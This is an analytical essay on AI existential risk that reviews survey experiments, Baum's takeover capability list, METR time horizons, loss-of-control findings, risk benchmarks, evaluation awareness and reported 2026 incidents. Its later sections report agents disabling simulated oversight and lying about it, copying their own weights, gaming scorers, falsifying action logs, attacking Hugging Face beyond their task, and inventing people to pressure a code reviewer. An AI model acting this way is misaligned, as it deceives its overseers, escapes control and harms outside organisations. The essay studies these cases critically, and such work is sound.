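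These examples show that the two concerns can coexist, but not how many more laws against discrimination legislators would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning a model's training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless. Brookings argues that because resources are limited, most of them should go to the more urgent harms.

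Brauner and Chan, who helped collect signatures for the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, reply that both kinds of harm have common causes. Nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, and competition rewards companies for releasing them too early. Independent audits could therefore catch both biased systems and systems that evade human control. That seems right, but an auditor still has to choose which tests to run first.

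### Testing the claim with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the dispute in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance.

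Participants were assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that tone would not vary between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

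The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and the third study. If the critics were right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the change in those ratings compared with the control group. The figure in brackets is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi give no result.

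| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one result supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would have less impact, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The other changes are all increases, though most are too uncertain to be strong evidence. In the third study, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

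This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about the critics' main worry. Participants rated each harm separately, so they could rate them all highly, whereas a regulator with twenty inspectors has to choose where to send them. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following the news for months. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

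Later studies have mostly tested related claims. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that public concern rises when campaigners talk about harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. This gives campaigners a reason to prefer those messages, but it does not show that warnings of extinction crowd them out. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage focused more on tangible harms to society than academic research did, which counts against the idea that predictions of doom had come to dominate the press. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for the years to 2030. No single area dominated, as weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 percent,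 just ahead of the centralisation of power and disinformation.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still treats the distraction claim as contested. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the simplest version of the claim, which concerns individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulation. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. It argues that AGI and superintelligence get outsized attention while highly capable existing models already need governing. It also finds gaps in how AI's social and political effects are addressed by longtermism, which stresses long-term risks, and effective altruism, which stresses using evidence to do good.

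Public opinion has also changed since the experiments. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,300 people, dated the day after Coxon resigned. In the poll, 64 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, and 80 percent expected extensive job losses within ten years. Critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but they suggest that many people have both fears. Testing whether institutions can address both risks at once would require comparing how much staff time and money regulators gave to fraud and discrimination cases before and after the warnings of September 2026.

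## Lists of dangerous capabilities, applied to current models

Baum's 2024 paper in *Risk Analysis* is the most direct attempt to name the abilities that would make a language model dangerous. He listed the capabilities an AI system might need to take over the world, checked the models of the time for each one, and judged how far short they fell.

### Baum's seven characteristics

Baum based the first six characteristics, all of them capabilities, on a list in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The seventh covers what a system would do with those capabilities.

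1. Intelligence amplification: the system can increase its own abilities, for instance by getting more computing power, copying itself or rewriting its code.
2. Strategizing: it can plan for distant goals even when intelligent opponents are trying to stop it.
3. Social manipulation: it can get people and institutions to help it, knowingly or not, through persuasion, trade, deception or threats.
4. Hacking: it can find and exploit security flaws, whether to escape its developer's limits or to seize other computers.
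5. Technology research: it can lead the development of new technologies, such as weapons, that give it power over people.
6. Economic productivity: it can earn money or do useful work that strengthens its position, up to the point where nobody needs human workers.
7. Dangerous goals: it pursues goals that would lead it to take over and then cause a catastrophe, either deliberately or as a by-product.

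Baum combines the seven characteristics, C1 to C7, in a formula for R, the risk of a takeover catastrophe from a given system: R = PT(C1...C6) × PK(C7). PT is the probability that the system is able to take over, which depends on its six capabilities. PK is the probability that a system with that ability would use it and cause a catastrophe, which depends on its goals.

Nobody can calculate R from this formula, because Baum does not say how the six capabilities combine into PT. He thinks they combine in a complex way, since they reinforce one another. A system that manipulates people well can trick an employee into revealing a password, and one that earns money can pay for more computing power. PT may also depend on capabilities that are not on the list.

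The formula explains why Baum focuses mostly on capabilities. If PT is tiny, R is tiny too, whatever the system's goals. But PT and PK may rise together. Baum considers the view that language models only recognise patterns in text, without understanding the world. A model like that might never form the idea of seizing resources, but it probably couldn't take over either. A model that understood the world well enough to take over might also have dangerous goals.

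R also leaves out part of the existential risk. It covers AI systems that gain control of the world, so it excludes a terrorist group that designs a pathogen using a model that stays under the group's control. A model with a low R could therefore still be a threat if people misused it.

Baum warns that a system might take over while lacking one of his seven characteristics, or fail despite having them all. The six capabilities come from writing about a single system that gains power quickly. Baum also describes a gradual takeover, in which people hand the economy over to many connected AI systems, much as in Bales's polycrisis model. Such systems might hardly need to hack anything, because people would have given them access. Baum deliberately gave little detail in his list, since a precise recipe for a dangerous AI could help somebody build one.

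### Baum's verdict on the models of 2024

Baum found that the language models of the time showed traces of all six capabilities but had large gaps in each. They were bad at strategizing, which he considered arguably the most important. In one test, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still makes sense when its word order is reversed, as "Alice likes Bob" does. GPT-4 produced "We need both to survive", which makes no sense in reverse ("Survive to both need we").

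Intelligence amplification worked only in narrow areas. One research group had language models write a million programming problems with solutions, then used these to improve the models' programming. But the best models were still improving mainly because companies spent huge sums on computing power and engineering. Baum wrote that he would be much more concerned if existing models were doing most of the leading research themselves.

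In hacking and technology research, Baum saw models helping people but not running their own operations. Some of the help was poor. Meta, for example, withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it kept making up science.

Models did better at social manipulation and economic productivity. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs, by falsely claiming to have impaired vision. But Baum saw serious limits to both abilities, since models often invented facts and the companies that sold them were losing money.

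He concluded that the probability that these models could take over was low, "perhaps very low". He gave three reasons for not calling it zero. The models might have capabilities that nobody had found, though he thought this unlikely after so many people had examined them. Nobody knows for certain what a takeover requires. And the models might be hiding their abilities to appear safe.

Any AI system could have hidden abilities, as Baum admits, so we can't use that possibility to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. His reassurance about undiscovered capabilities is also weaker for a new model. Millions of people had used GPT-4 by the time he wrote, whereas a newly released model has had only its developer's tests and perhaps a few outside ones.

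### The same list in 2026

Baum recommended watching for growth in the six capabilities as a warning sign, and plenty of newer evidence is now available to compare with his. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises much of it. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the report or guided it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete.

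The table sets the newer evidence beside Baum's. The last column lists what a takeover might require and the evidence does not show.

| Characteristic | Baum in 2024 | Newer evidence | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Worked only in narrow areas | Progress in automating AI research (Bengio and colleagues) | A model doing most of the leading research itself |
| Strategizing | Failed simple planning tasks | Even odds of success on tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours (METR) | Plans that last for months against determined opponents |
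| Social manipulation | Could deceive, but often wrote nonsense | AI-generated content as effective as human-written content in some experiments (Bengio and colleagues) | Winning enough people's help to seize power and keep it |
| Hacking | A tool for human hackers | Break-ins at outside organisations during tests, disclosed in July 2026 | Holding on to essential systems once defenders respond |
| Technology research | A tool for scientists, often unreliable | Several developers unable to rule out meaningful help for novices with biological weapons (Bengio and colleagues) | Developing a decisive technology without human researchers |
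| Economic productivity | Limited, with a doubtful business model | Workers 15 to 30 percent more productive in most workplace experiments (Bengio and colleagues) | An economy that runs without people |
| Dangerous goals | Unresolved | Models that disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests (Bengio and colleagues) | A lasting goal that would lead a model to seize power |

Strategizing has probably changed most. To measure it, METR compares a model's results with the time skilled people need for the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success is its 50 percent time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish the work much faster than a person would.

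Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data, lists a 50 percent time horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, but even a 5.3-hour task is far more demanding than reversing a short sentence.

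The horizon is much shorter if the model has to succeed 80 percent of the time rather than half the time. At 80 percent, it rose from about 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, an increase of less than half. The horizon at 50 percent more than doubled between the two models.

Reliability matters because a takeover would take many steps. If a plan has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of success, the whole plan works about 11 percent of the time. If each step has a 50 percent chance, it works about once in a thousand attempts. An AI system could retry a failed step, and thousands of copies could try at once, so the odds of success might be much higher. But some steps can't be retried unnoticed. A failed break-in may alert the defenders, who then close the gap and start looking for the intruder.

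These figures also go out of date quickly. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, it grows almost sevenfold in a year. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. METR also says that it may test a model well after its release, or not at all, so a model can be in wide use before anyone has measured its horizon.

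Baum's main argument for reassurance is now out of date. He thought models would need additional capabilities to go from assisting human hackers to carrying out operations themselves, but the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 showed that at least some models had gained some of those capabilities. Breaking in is still much easier than keeping control of power grids or armies while their owners fight back.

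Less has changed on technology research as it relates to takeover. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These results are a good reason for caution, but they don't demonstrate that the models would provide such help. They also mainly concern people misusing a model, which Baum's formula leaves out. His fifth characteristic requires the system to lead the research itself.

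Economic productivity can be impressive and still fall far short of what a takeover needs. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Yet Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and overall employment, though other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the most exposed occupations. Neither this wide use nor these effects on jobs are close to the ability to keep operating without human support, which Vermeer's team at RAND listed among the requirements for AI to cause human extinction.

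Baum assessed models such as GPT-4, so his verdict can't be cited as an assessment of a model released in 2026. He found those models weakest at intelligence amplification, strategizing, hacking and technology research, and models have since improved greatly at strategizing and hacking. PT must now be higher, but it may still be low, because none of this evidence shows a model combining the six capabilities over a long period against people trying to stop it.

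### The international finding on loss of control

Bengio and colleagues studied much the same danger, which they call "loss of control". It occurs when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They concluded that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

Their list of capabilities overlaps with Baum's. It includes acting independently towards long-term goals, persuasion and deception, and it adds several that would help a system escape supervision:

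- working out what people believe and intend;
- using information about itself and its situation, including whether it is being tested;
- getting round or switching off monitoring;
- copying itself to other computers and adapting there.

The list omits economic productivity and technology research, perhaps because a system could escape control without first building an economy. It is therefore better suited to the early stages of a takeover, and Baum's list to what the system would need afterwards.

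Bengio and colleagues, like Baum, require both dangerous capabilities and a tendency to use them harmfully. They also require that people deploy the system somewhere that gives it the opportunity to do so, a condition that Baum's formula does not separate out.

Laboratory tests have produced simple versions of several of these behaviours. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. One game-playing AI told another player it had been silent because it was on the phone with its girlfriend. In another experiment, researchers gave a model access to files described as its own weights, and the model copied them to a new server.

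The models usually failed in basic ways, or the researchers caught them. To copy itself in the outside world, a model would have to get computing power from a cloud provider, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on tasks of this kind. Both did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but had more mixed results on the others.

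These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but they don't show that it is common. The instruction to succeed at all costs invites a model to break rules, and an ordinary user is unlikely to give it. But millions of people give models instructions every day, and a few of those will be just as reckless. A model might also have a misaligned goal, one that conflicts with its developer's intentions, that nobody asked for. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

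Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". This is probably the most authoritative judgement in a sceptic's favour, because several of the experts behind it take the risk of extinction very seriously, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, a senior adviser. Bengio and colleagues also say that nobody can yet tell reliably whether today's capabilities would grow into a loss-of-control risk, or at what level a model would become dangerous enough to require mandatory safeguards.

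The judgement dates from February 2026, and much of the evidence for it concerns models from 2025. One of the main arguments was that agents lost track of long tasks and could not cope with unexpected obstacles. METR's later result for Claude Mythos Preview and the July disclosures about break-ins weaken that argument but don't refute the conclusion, since a 16-hour task is still short compared with a campaign to escape human control.

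The finding also covers only active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people supervising it. Bengio and colleagues treat gradual loss of control separately, so the finding offers little reassurance about Baum's slower route to takeover.

### The claim that language models pose no existential threat

Baum leaves some room for doubt, as do Bengio and colleagues. The strongest denial came in 2024, when the University of Bath announced without qualification that ChatGPT and other large language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". The announcement, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), described a study by Lu and colleagues at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. The team, led by Iryna Gurevych, presented the study at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language technology.

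*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by studying the smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1 percent of the additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

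If models can suddenly learn to add, they might also suddenly learn to plan an attack. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, who co-wrote the study, said it addressed this fear that larger models would unpredictably acquire hazardous abilities such as reasoning and planning.

The team proposed a less alarming explanation, called in-context learning. This means working out how to do a task from examples in the request. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, illustrate it with the following text:

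1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =

A suitable model outputs 12. It must infer from the examples that each answer is one more than the ordinary sum, then apply the same rule. Its weights do not change, so it retains nothing from the examples once they are removed.

Earlier researchers had often put such examples in their tests. Others had used models with instruction tuning, which is extra training on instructions and suitable responses. Either kind of help could make a model seem to have a general reasoning ability when it was following a pattern. The Bath and Darmstadt team therefore tested each kind separately.

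According to a summary by Berti and colleagues, the team tested four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than random guessing on 20 of them. The two exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which a model can answer from memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words, which requires skill with language but little reasoning. The team concluded that in-context learning was essential to the supposedly emergent abilities, and that instruction tuning improved performance without creating real reasoning.

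According to the University of Bath, the team ran thousands of experiments and found that in-context learning, memory and skill with language could together account for what the models could and could not do. The university's announcement also called language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe".

The experiments do not support that last step. Explaining how a model does something does not make the result less dangerous. If a model finds a security flaw by extending patterns from thousands of earlier flaws, the owner of the vulnerable computer is no safer than if the model had reasoned like a person.

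Needing explicit instructions doesn't make a model much safer either, because somebody who wants to cause a catastrophe will supply them. The announcement acknowledges that people can misuse language models for fake news and fraud, but it gives no reason why misuse would be limited to those.

A model could also become an existential threat even if its abilities grew exactly as its developer had predicted. Developers deliberately train models to write software and carry out research, and both skills are on Baum's list.

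Gurevych was more careful than the headline. She said the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", and that the evidence did not support the claim that complex thinking skills associated with specific threats were emerging. That was a reasonable conclusion about the models her team had tested, and it counted against the fear that they were already developing hidden reasoning abilities. But even in 2024, it did not justify the claim that there was no existential threat.

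Researchers still disagree about whether abilities really appear suddenly. Berti and colleagues describe an influential argument that the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. If an answer has to be completely right, a model that improves steadily may seem to go from failure to success all at once. When researchers gave partial credit for each correct digit, GPT-3's arithmetic seemed to improve smoothly. Berti and colleagues are unconvinced, because an answer with only one wrong digit can still be far off. A model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, instead of 9724, is off by 7,000.

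A newer study in their survey, by Zhao and colleagues, suggests that both sides are partly right. They trained many copies of the same model from different random starting points. At certain sizes, some copies succeeded at a task and others failed, with few in between. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, even though any single model might seem to gain the ability abruptly. This is little comfort to someone judging a particular model, because a developer might be able to predict that 30 percent of such models would acquire an ability without knowing whether its own would be among them.

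### Whether the denial holds for newer models

Berti and colleagues doubt that the Bath and Darmstadt results apply to more recent models. Developers now train many models by rewarding successful answers, and let them work through a problem step by step before replying. OpenAI's o3, one of these reasoning models, scored 87.7 percent on a set of doctoral-level science questions and outperformed human experts. None of the four model families in the original study was trained this way.

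Members of the original team later argued that high scores don't settle the matter, because a model may have seen similar questions in its training data. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families and compared each kind of tuned model with the original version, which was given examples in the prompt instead. The tuned models tended to do well and badly on the same tasks as the originals. Bigoulaeva and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning leaves a model within limits set by its original training data.

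That seems a fair reading for the models tested, which had only 7 or 13 billion weights. But a correlation does not show where the limits are, because two models can do worst on the same tasks even if one is far more capable. Ordinary instruction tuning also differs from the training that produced o3, so the experiment can't show that newer methods have the same limits.

Bonial and colleagues offer the most developed version of the argument, updated in October 2026. They argue that a language model extends patterns from its training data, and that the request determines which patterns it uses. They reject both the view that language models merely repeat likely words and the view that they reason as people do at their best. They sort mental skills by difficulty and say that language models can remember and, to some extent, understand, but cannot apply what they know to a truly unfamiliar problem.

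Bonial and colleagues cite tests that change the rules of a familiar task. Models that are good at ordinary arithmetic do worse in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and 8 + 1 is written as 10. Someone who had grasped the principle of addition should be able to adapt. They also cite a test in which children aged 9 to 11 had to identify tactless remarks in short stories. The children scored 0.82 on average, about twice the best models' score. But those models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about a model released three years later.

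Bonial and colleagues say a model would prove their account incomplete if it kept solving unfamiliar problems even after testers had changed them so that patterns from the training data could not help. This is a much better test than an examination score, but it is hard to carry out on a commercial model whose training data is secret.

Some of the newest results are evidence against them. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026. The testers estimated how long a task, measured by the time a person needs, the model can complete half the time without writing out its reasoning. Their estimate was between 8 minutes and an hour, and most likely 15 to 40 minutes. They had earlier predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

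Astra did much better than earlier models on puzzles that require several steps of reasoning, and on a version of the Sally-Anne test. In that test, a child has to understand that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she does not know that Anne has moved it. Both the test and many of the puzzles are well known, so Astra may have learned from similar examples. The results therefore fall short of the proof that Bonial and colleagues ask for, but they make it harder to use the failures of older models as evidence about Astra. They also raise a concern about oversight, because developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and this check becomes less useful as the model manages longer tasks without writing anything down.

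Even if Bonial and colleagues are right, their argument covers only models that work with text alone. They explicitly exclude agents and models connected to tools, because memory, feedback and outside programs can greatly change what a model can do. Baum had already suggested in 2024 that language models might be most likely to contribute to a takeover when combined with other kinds of software. Many models in use in 2026 are connected to tools, so the argument does not apply to them as deployed.

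## What tests, incidents and a clean record can show

A model could have every dangerous skill on Baum's list and still never do anything terrible, so people debating a released model soon turn to its behavior. Those who see a threat cite alarming test results and the break-ins of July 2026. Defenders answer that hundreds of millions of people use these models every week without a catastrophe. All of this is evidence, but it usually supports a narrower conclusion than people draw from it.

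### Two benchmarks for existential threat

*Can LLMs Threaten Human Survival?* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, a fixed set of test items for comparing models, called ExistBench. It has 2,138 items, half in Chinese and half in English. People wrote 70 of them, and a language model produced variations on these. Every item sets up a conflict between an AI assistant and humans, over something like revenge or escape from control, and the model under test has to continue the text. Cui and colleagues chose a method that limits the effect of safety training, because research they cite shows that models get worse at playing a character as the character gets more wicked.

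Each continuation gets two scores. The resistance rate measures how hostile it is towards humans, and the threat rate measures the extent to which it includes actions that could really harm them. A language model did much of the scoring, guided by examples from human scorers.

Cui and colleagues tested ten models from four Chinese developers. Even when instructed to serve humans faithfully, the models had resistance rates of 22 to 66 percent and threat rates of 5 to 40 percent on the English items. On an older set of harmful requests, both rates were below 10 percent for every model. In another experiment, the models could use equal numbers of simulated tools for protecting humans and for destroying them, and they strongly tended to pick the destructive ones.

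Hostile text like this is a poor measure of threat. A language model first learns to predict how a text continues, and a text about a resentful machine usually ends badly for the humans. Cui and colleagues found that the threatening words depended heavily on the parts of the opening in which humans mistreat the AI, and they conclude that models tend to retaliate. But a model that was only keeping the story consistent would produce the same pattern. The threat rate also counts actions that an AI could carry out "now or in the future", so a model can score highly by describing an attack it has no means of making.

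ExistBench still has some value because an agent acts by writing text, including its instructions to tools, and a model that readily continues a hostile plan in writing might do the same with real tools. The experiments are decent evidence that if somebody gets past these models' safety training, little else in them would stop them from serving a catastrophic purpose. This is relevant to whether somebody could turn a model's capability to a catastrophic end, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model has the capability or the access, or whether defences would fail.

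A polite, accurate answer to a question about growing a pathogen would be far more dangerous than an angry speech, but its resistance rate would be zero.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is broader. Seven of its 94 dimensions concern catastrophic and existential risks: loss of control and power seeking, malicious self-replication, goal misalignment, unintended autonomy, AI-enabled mass harm, autonomous weapons, and loss of human agency, meaning that people come to depend on AI for their thinking. Twenty-two models answered questions about imagined scenarios, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for six of the models. The average is over all seven dimensions.

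| Model | Average | Self-replication | Mass harm | Loss of control | Loss of human agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 33 | 18 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 13 | 47 | 0 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 | 20 | 59 | 7 | 37 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 43 | 87 | 6 | 48 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 100 | 73 | 43 | 92 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 68 | 100 | 52 | 93 | 96 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest average of the 22 models and Doubao-Seed-1.8 the highest, but the averages are not a ranking of existential threats, because they give every dimension the same weight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a much safer average than Qwen3-Max-Thinking, yet it gave unsafe answers about mass harm ten times as often. Which of the two is more worrying depends on whether one fears misuse or loss of control.

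GPT-4o shows even more clearly how the averages can mislead. The 2024 model scored four times as badly as GPT-5.2, which is newer and far more capable. GPT-4o also gave an unsafe answer to every question about self-replication, but it had mixed results when the UK's AI Security Institute had it attempt the tasks involved. The benchmark measures how readily a model gives unsafe answers about imagined situations. Developers have become better at preventing such answers while making their models more powerful, so a model's score may improve as its potential for harm grows.

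Good behaviour on one kind of test may not carry over to another. When Tong and colleagues had the same models direct an imagined robot, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 69 percent of the unsafe instructions, more than any other model.

### Why passing proves less than failing

Suppose that one model in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with others. Among 100,000 models, the results would be as follows.

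| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Passed | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models are dangerous, so a flag raises the probability of danger from 0.1 percent to about 1.8 percent. Most flags are false alarms, even though the test is a good one, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. A 1.8 percent chance that a model could end humanity would still be a strong reason to stop and investigate. Of the 94,915 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or about 1 in 9,500.

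If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, 50 of them pass. The probability of danger after a pass is then about 1 in 1,900, not much lower than the 1 in 1,000 before the test. A flag from this weaker test still raises the probability about tenfold, to 1 percent. Missing dangerous models therefore reduces the value of a pass far more than the value of a flag.

Nobody knows what share of existentially threatening models any test would catch, because no one has a model known to be an existential threat to try it on. Researchers can deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether the test catches it, but a model that became dangerous in some other way might look quite different.

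One good reason to think that tests miss a lot is weak elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, and testers who do it badly will underestimate the model. When Tong and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B directly for help with environmentally harmful acts, it gave unsafe answers 0.7 percent of the time. When they used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, the figure rose to 32 percent. The weights were the same both times, so a tester who stopped after the direct questions would have passed the model without seeing how often jailbreaks work on it.

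According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in a November 2026 research paper that a model may refuse a request at first and then comply after several follow-up questions, so tests with a single prompt miss the problem. Test questions may also be in the training data. If so, a model can pass by recognising them. And the AI judges that score many tests may accept a harmful answer because it comes with a warning.

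If testers get a model to design a working attack, they have shown that it can. If they fail, the model may still have an ability they didn't find. Testers usually have a few weeks to look, while the public can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

The other reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes the worst case, deceptive alignment, in which an agent behaves safely during evaluation and pursues other objectives after deployment. Evaluation awareness can also spoil a test when the model has no hidden plan, as long as it behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested.

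OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what the company calls metagaming, in which a model reasons explicitly about how its training or evaluation works in order to score better. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents read about the test online and came to believe that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer as well as whether it was right. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, but the agents spent days trying to deceive it, acting on a false belief that the testers did not know they held.

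Some agents also tried to alter the record of what they had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained at least one falsified action, where the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The cases METR found were small trials, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But testers read the same transcripts, and METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

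Reading a model's written reasoning may not reliably reveal evaluation awareness either. Business Standard repeats an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some unreleased models at leading companies show signs of concealing their reasoning from the people who monitor it. This second-hand, anonymous account deserves less weight than METR's findings.

Running more tests helps only if they catch dangerous models that the others miss. If the errors of three tests like the one in the table were independent, a model that passed all three would have about a 1 in 860,000 chance of being dangerous. But if the dangerous models that pass the first test do so because they can detect when they are being tested, they will also pass the second and third, and the extra passes add no reassurance.

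Evaluation awareness can also make a failed test less informative. A model that treats a test as a game may do things it would not do if it treated the consequences as real. Both those who accuse a model of being a threat and those who defend it therefore have reason to want tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but both restrictions failed. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

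According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster before staff discovered them after a security alert on 19 July. An internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release was mainly responsible, though agents running on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

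METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they thought the scorer would reject answers reached by cheating. OpenAI adds that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from the 198 that no model had ever solved. Those tasks may have been impossible, and nothing the agents took from Hugging Face could have improved their scores.

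Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. METR looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 percent quickly took part. A discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, describes one of the exceptions, an agent that called the activity malicious and refused to participate.

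Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with more access than outsiders usually get. But they could not question the model that was mainly responsible, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report discloses any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

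### The British institute's runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, had an incident of its own later that month. It was running a single hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most that the models could do. On 28 July security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system, and within about an hour they had stopped every run.

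AISI found that agents had gone beyond their task in 10 of the 122 runs and counted 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to software that the public uses. It invented several people and used them to press the human in charge to accept the code, but that person refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the attempts.

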